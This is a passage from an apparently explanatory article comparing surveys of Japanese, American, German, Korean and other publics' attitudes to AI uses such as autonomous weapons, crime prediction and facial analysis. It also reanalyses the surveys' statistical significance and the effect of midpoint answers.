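| Shopping recommendations | 3.85 | 3.68 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Dead singer's voice | 4.08 | 4.17 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Crime prediction | 4.10 | 4.31 | −0.21 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

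Japanese and American respondents differed most on weapons research. Japanese respondents leaned towards disagreeing with it, while Americans were almost exactly neutral. The widest gap on any single item was on whether the research makes sense (4.61 in Japan, 3.13 in the United States).

Americans also put the four uses in a different order. They disagreed most with crime prediction, then with the dead singer's voice, and less with weapons. The strong concern about weapons found in Japan may therefore not extend to other countries.

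The two countries' answers to questions about law and explanation differed widely in all four scenarios, even crime prediction, where their answers on culture, tradition and religion were nearly the same. Averaged over the scenarios, the widest gap (0.89) was on whether individuals are given a sufficient explanation.

There are two exceptions to the pattern. Americans were more negative about the dead singer's voice and crime prediction, but only on the general question about agreement. Japanese respondents objected less than Americans to research on crime prediction, but were considerably less satisfied with the policies and laws around it (4.68 against 4.09 for Americans). Someone can hold both views if they want research to continue under better rules.

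The same people answered all the questions, and their answers to the different items were strongly correlated, so the items are not 52 independent pieces of evidence. The size of the gaps is more informative than the count of 50 out of 52.

### Statistical significance

Hartwig and Ikkatai report that none of the differences between the countries is statistically significant. They based this on each difference being smaller than the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average.

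This comparison shows how much the two populations overlap. Many Americans are more worried about autonomous weapons than many Japanese people are. But the usual significance test checks whether a gap between two averages could have arisen by chance, because each survey reached only about 1,000 people. That test uses the standard error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

Hartwig and Ikkatai do not publish standard deviations for the items, so any calculation has to assume one. A value of 1.7 is plausible for a seven-point scale. With 1,108 respondents in Japan and 1,063 in the United States, the standard error of a gap is then:

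1.7 × √(1/1,108 + 1/1,063) ≈ 0.07

By convention, a gap of more than about two standard errors counts as statistically significant. The gap in agreement on weapons is more than 12 standard errors, so chance is not a realistic explanation. The gap on crime prediction is about three standard errors, and the one on shopping recommendations is slightly more than two. The gap on the dead singer's voice is only about one, so the survey is not good evidence that the two countries differ in their agreement with that research.

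On the same assumption, 42 of the 52 gaps exceed two standard errors, far more than the two or three that chance alone would probably produce. The result for weapons also holds whatever standard deviation is assumed. The largest possible on this scale is about 3, if half the respondents choose 1 and the other half choose 7, and even then the weapons gap would be about seven standard errors.

A statistically significant difference can still be modest. With a standard deviation of 1.7 and answers that roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Japanese respondent would disagree more with weapons research than a randomly chosen American about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries did not differ.

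The standard error also accounts only for the chance variation expected in random samples. Both samples came from online panels, which may attract different kinds of people in the two countries. For example, 167 of the American respondents had been to graduate school, compared with 63 of the Japanese.

### Midpoint answers

Japanese respondents chose the midpoint, 4, for 36% of their answers, compared with 20% for Americans. Midpoint answers pull an average towards 4, so where Americans approve of something, the extra midpoint answers in Japan raise the Japanese average. This makes Japan look more negative even if the people who take a side think alike in both countries.

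If people who took a side had the same average in both countries, this effect would make the Japanese average 0.8 times as far from the midpoint of 4 as the American one, since 64% of Japanese answers and 80% of American answers were off the midpoint (0.64 ÷ 0.80 = 0.8).

On whether research on shopping recommendations makes sense, the American average was 2.97, or 1.03 below the midpoint, and the Japanese average was 3.71. If the Japanese had differed only in choosing the midpoint more often, their average would have been about 3.18. Extra midpoint answers would therefore account for roughly 0.2 of the 0.74 gap. This is only an illustration, because the midpoint shares used here, 36% for Japan and 20% for the United States, are averages over all 52 items and may differ for a single item.

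Midpoint answers can't move an average from one side of 4 to the other, so they can't explain the gap on the 28 of 52 items where the Japanese average is above 4 and the American one is below it. On another 10, both averages are above 4 and the Japanese one is higher, so the Japanese preference for the midpoint makes the gap look smaller. That preference could explain part of Japan's more negative score on only 12 items.

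One of the 28 questions is about agreement with weapons research. If the overall shares applied to that question, the people who took a side would average about 5.3 in Japan and 3.9 in the United States, a gap of 1.4 instead of 0.92.

However, the preference for the midpoint may help explain the two exceptions. Both countries' averages for agreement with the singer's voice and crime prediction are above the midpoint of 4, but Japan's are closer to it. Some of the apparent American opposition may reflect a greater willingness to take a side.

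Americans could also look more favourable if they tend to choose low numbers whatever the question, because the positive answer was always at the low end of the scale. But that tendency would not explain why the countries differ so much on weapons and so little on crime prediction.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Hartwig and Ikkatai suggest that Japan's constitution, which renounces war, may influence Japanese attitudes to weapons. They add that autonomous weapons could benefit the United States more directly because it has intervened in various countries. They also mention that Japanese AI guidelines do not focus on these weapons.

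These explanations fit the results, but the survey did not test them, since it had no questions about the constitution, military policy or war. A future survey could measure attitudes to these subjects and check whether the gap is smaller between Japanese and American respondents who share them.

Hartwig and Ikkatai suggest that Japanese answers were more negative overall because Japan's population is ageing and older people tend to be more concerned. This is unlikely to be a direct cause, because the average age in their samples was 44.8 in Japan and 44.4 in the United States. In their decision tree on weapons, 46% of the clear answers from Americans over 45 were negative, compared with 80% of those from Japanese respondents of all ages.

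Age could still affect concern differently in the two countries. Americans aged 50 or over spent an average of 4.0 hours a day on a PC or smartphone, compared with 2.6 hours for Japanese respondents of the same age. If familiarity with technology reduces concern, older Americans may be less wary. But the gap in use was just as large among all respondents (4.9 hours against 3.1), so it is not specific to older people.

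Knowledge of AI may also contribute to the gap, but it probably does not account for most of it. On the AI quiz, 49% of Japanese respondents answered all three questions correctly, compared with 28% of Americans, and people who know more about AI tend to be more concerned. But even among Japanese respondents with only one or two correct answers, 73% of the clear answers on weapons were negative, compared with the American figure of 36%.

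The two countries' different regulations may partly explain the results on the legal items. Hartwig and Ikkatai add that ratings of explanation and transparency can depend on how much a country supports public outreach by scientists.

### Germany

The segments study added Germany to the comparison. According to its abstract, the most striking difference between the countries was over weapons, which concerned Japanese respondents more than Americans or Germans. The difference between Japan and the United States therefore appeared again in new samples.

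Kanazawa University lists the concerns that stood out in each country:

| Scenario | Japan | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead singer's voice | | Ethical, social | Ethical, social |
| Shopping recommendations | Legal | | Ethical |
| Autonomous weapons | Ethical, social, legal | | Ethical |
| Crime prediction | | Ethical, social, legal | |

An empty cell does not mean that people in that country were unconcerned. "Social" refers to the question on tradition.

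German respondents shared the ethical concern about weapons but not the wider set of concerns reported for Japan. On shopping recommendations, Germans worried about ethics and Japanese respondents about law, so the same technology might need a different kind of public discussion in each country. According to the University of Tokyo release, official American guidelines emphasise the social benefits of AI and mention long-term risks, while European ones emphasise people's rights and responsibilities. The study did not test whether guidelines influence public opinion or the other way round.

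The English release is inconsistent about crime prediction. According to its opening summary, Japanese people are more concerned about AI used to fight crime, but according to its detailed results, Americans are. The Japanese release also lists only Americans as more concerned, so the English summary is probably a mistake.

Even the detailed version does not fit the 2020 data easily. On the three items that the segments study kept, Japanese respondents were slightly more negative than Americans about crime prediction on ethics (by 0.10) and tradition (0.07), and much more negative on law (0.59). Opinion could have changed in nine months, but a simpler possibility is that the list may partly reflect which uses worried people more than other uses within the same country. In 2020, Americans rated crime prediction worst of the four scenarios on tradition and law, and second worst on ethics. On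 that reading, crime prediction stands out among Americans and weapons among Japanese respondents, regardless of which country has the higher score.

### What AI should infer from a face

Later studies moved away from the four original scenarios. For *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI* (2024), Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, including Yokoyama, Ikkatai and Hartwig, surveyed 4,468 people between December 2022 and March 2023: 1,123 in Argentina, 1,068 in Japan, 1,107 in Kenya and 1,170 in the United States.

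Respondents read about a fictitious company whose AI draws conclusions about people from portraits. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two versions, in which the company uses the conclusions either to choose advertisements on social media or to decide which job applicants to interview. Respondents then considered eight conclusions in random order: age, gender, skin colour, whether the person wears glasses, emotional expression, beauty, intelligence and trustworthiness. They rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the AI's inference was justifiable in each case, and explained each rating in one or two sentences.

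Among respondents from the four countries, the Japanese were the most critical of the AI system and the Kenyans the most favourable. People in every country viewed the system more negatively in hiring than in advertising. Respondents in all four countries tended to oppose AI judging people's intelligence and trustworthiness, but they disagreed widely about beauty and skin colour.

The written answers are the study's main advantage over the 2022 surveys, in which people could only choose numbers. The researchers collected 35,579 explanations, developed categories by hand from some of them and trained software to sort the rest. The most common arguments, found in 43% of responses, concerned whether a face provides any evidence for the conclusion. One respondent objected that a scan cannot reveal IQ. Another 18% of responses dealt with whether AI can draw the conclusion, and 17% with whether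 the conclusion is relevant to the decision. These figures combine all four countries, so they do not show which arguments made Japanese respondents more critical.

Part of the gap between Japan and Kenya may come from age. The samples matched each country's population on broad age groups, so 45% of the Japanese respondents were 55 or older, compared with 14% of the Kenyans. Older people were more sceptical of AI in the earlier surveys, and they may be more sceptical of facial analysis too. The American sample was closer in age to the Japanese one, with 36% aged 55 or older.

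Ullstein and colleagues avoided explaining the results through national culture. They expected disagreement within each country and found it. The English and Japanese versions of the survey used words for "justifiable", but the Spanish version used *razonable* ("reasonable"), which the team considered more suitable for Argentina. Earlier research had suggested that such changes in wording make little difference.

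### Comparisons with South Korea

The 2024 study by Ikkatai and colleagues added South Korea to the comparison of Japan, the United States and Germany. According to its title on Kavli IPMU's list, the study examined how attitudes to AI for voices, recruiting, faces and immigration relate to awareness of diversity. Discrimination is more central to these uses than to the original scenarios, because an employer or immigration office that relies on AI could treat some groups worse than others.

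Another study, published by Cho, Yokoyama and others in 2025, compared awareness of AI's environmental impact in Japan and South Korea, surveying 700 people in each country. Cho gives the main results in *academic activity*, a page on a personal website. About 22% in Japan said they were aware of the impact, compared with 51% in South Korea. With samples of this size, chance cannot plausibly explain the 29-point gap.

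Men, people with higher incomes and people with more education were more likely to report awareness. The researchers suggest that limiting the environmental damage AI causes receives less attention in both countries than using AI to help the environment, even though people there are very aware of climate change and AI.

These figures measure awareness, not concern. People who have never heard of AI's environmental impact cannot worry about it, so concern in Japan might increase if more people learned about it. The figures also rely on what people said they knew, so if Japanese respondents are more reluctant to claim knowledge, the true gap is smaller than 29 points.

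### International polls

Polls about AI in general have not always shown Japan as more negative than the United States. Hartwig and Ikkatai cite a 2020 report by Funk and colleagues in which 65% of people in Japan said AI had mostly been a good thing for society, compared with 44% in the United States. One might expect the opposite from the ELSI score survey, but the questions were very different. Someone can believe AI has been good for society so far and still object to autonomous weapons or find the law inadequate.

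More recent polling is less favourable. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*, which uses data from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, describes Japanese respondents as pessimistic about AI on several measures. In this respect, Japan resembles several Western countries and is much less optimistic than some other Asian countries. The pessimism persists even though the government promotes AI. The foundation compares the situation to that of Japan's My Number identity card, which the government promoted despite lasting public criticism.

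Japan looks less unusual when more countries are compared. KPMG's 2025 survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries found that people in many emerging economies use AI more and view it more favourably. The Kenyan answers on facial analysis fit that pattern, as does the contrast between Japan and much of Asia.

The change from the 2020 poll does not establish that Japanese people have become more pessimistic, because the polls had different questions. ChatGPT was also released between the polls, so many people may have had a different technology in mind when they later answered a question about "AI".
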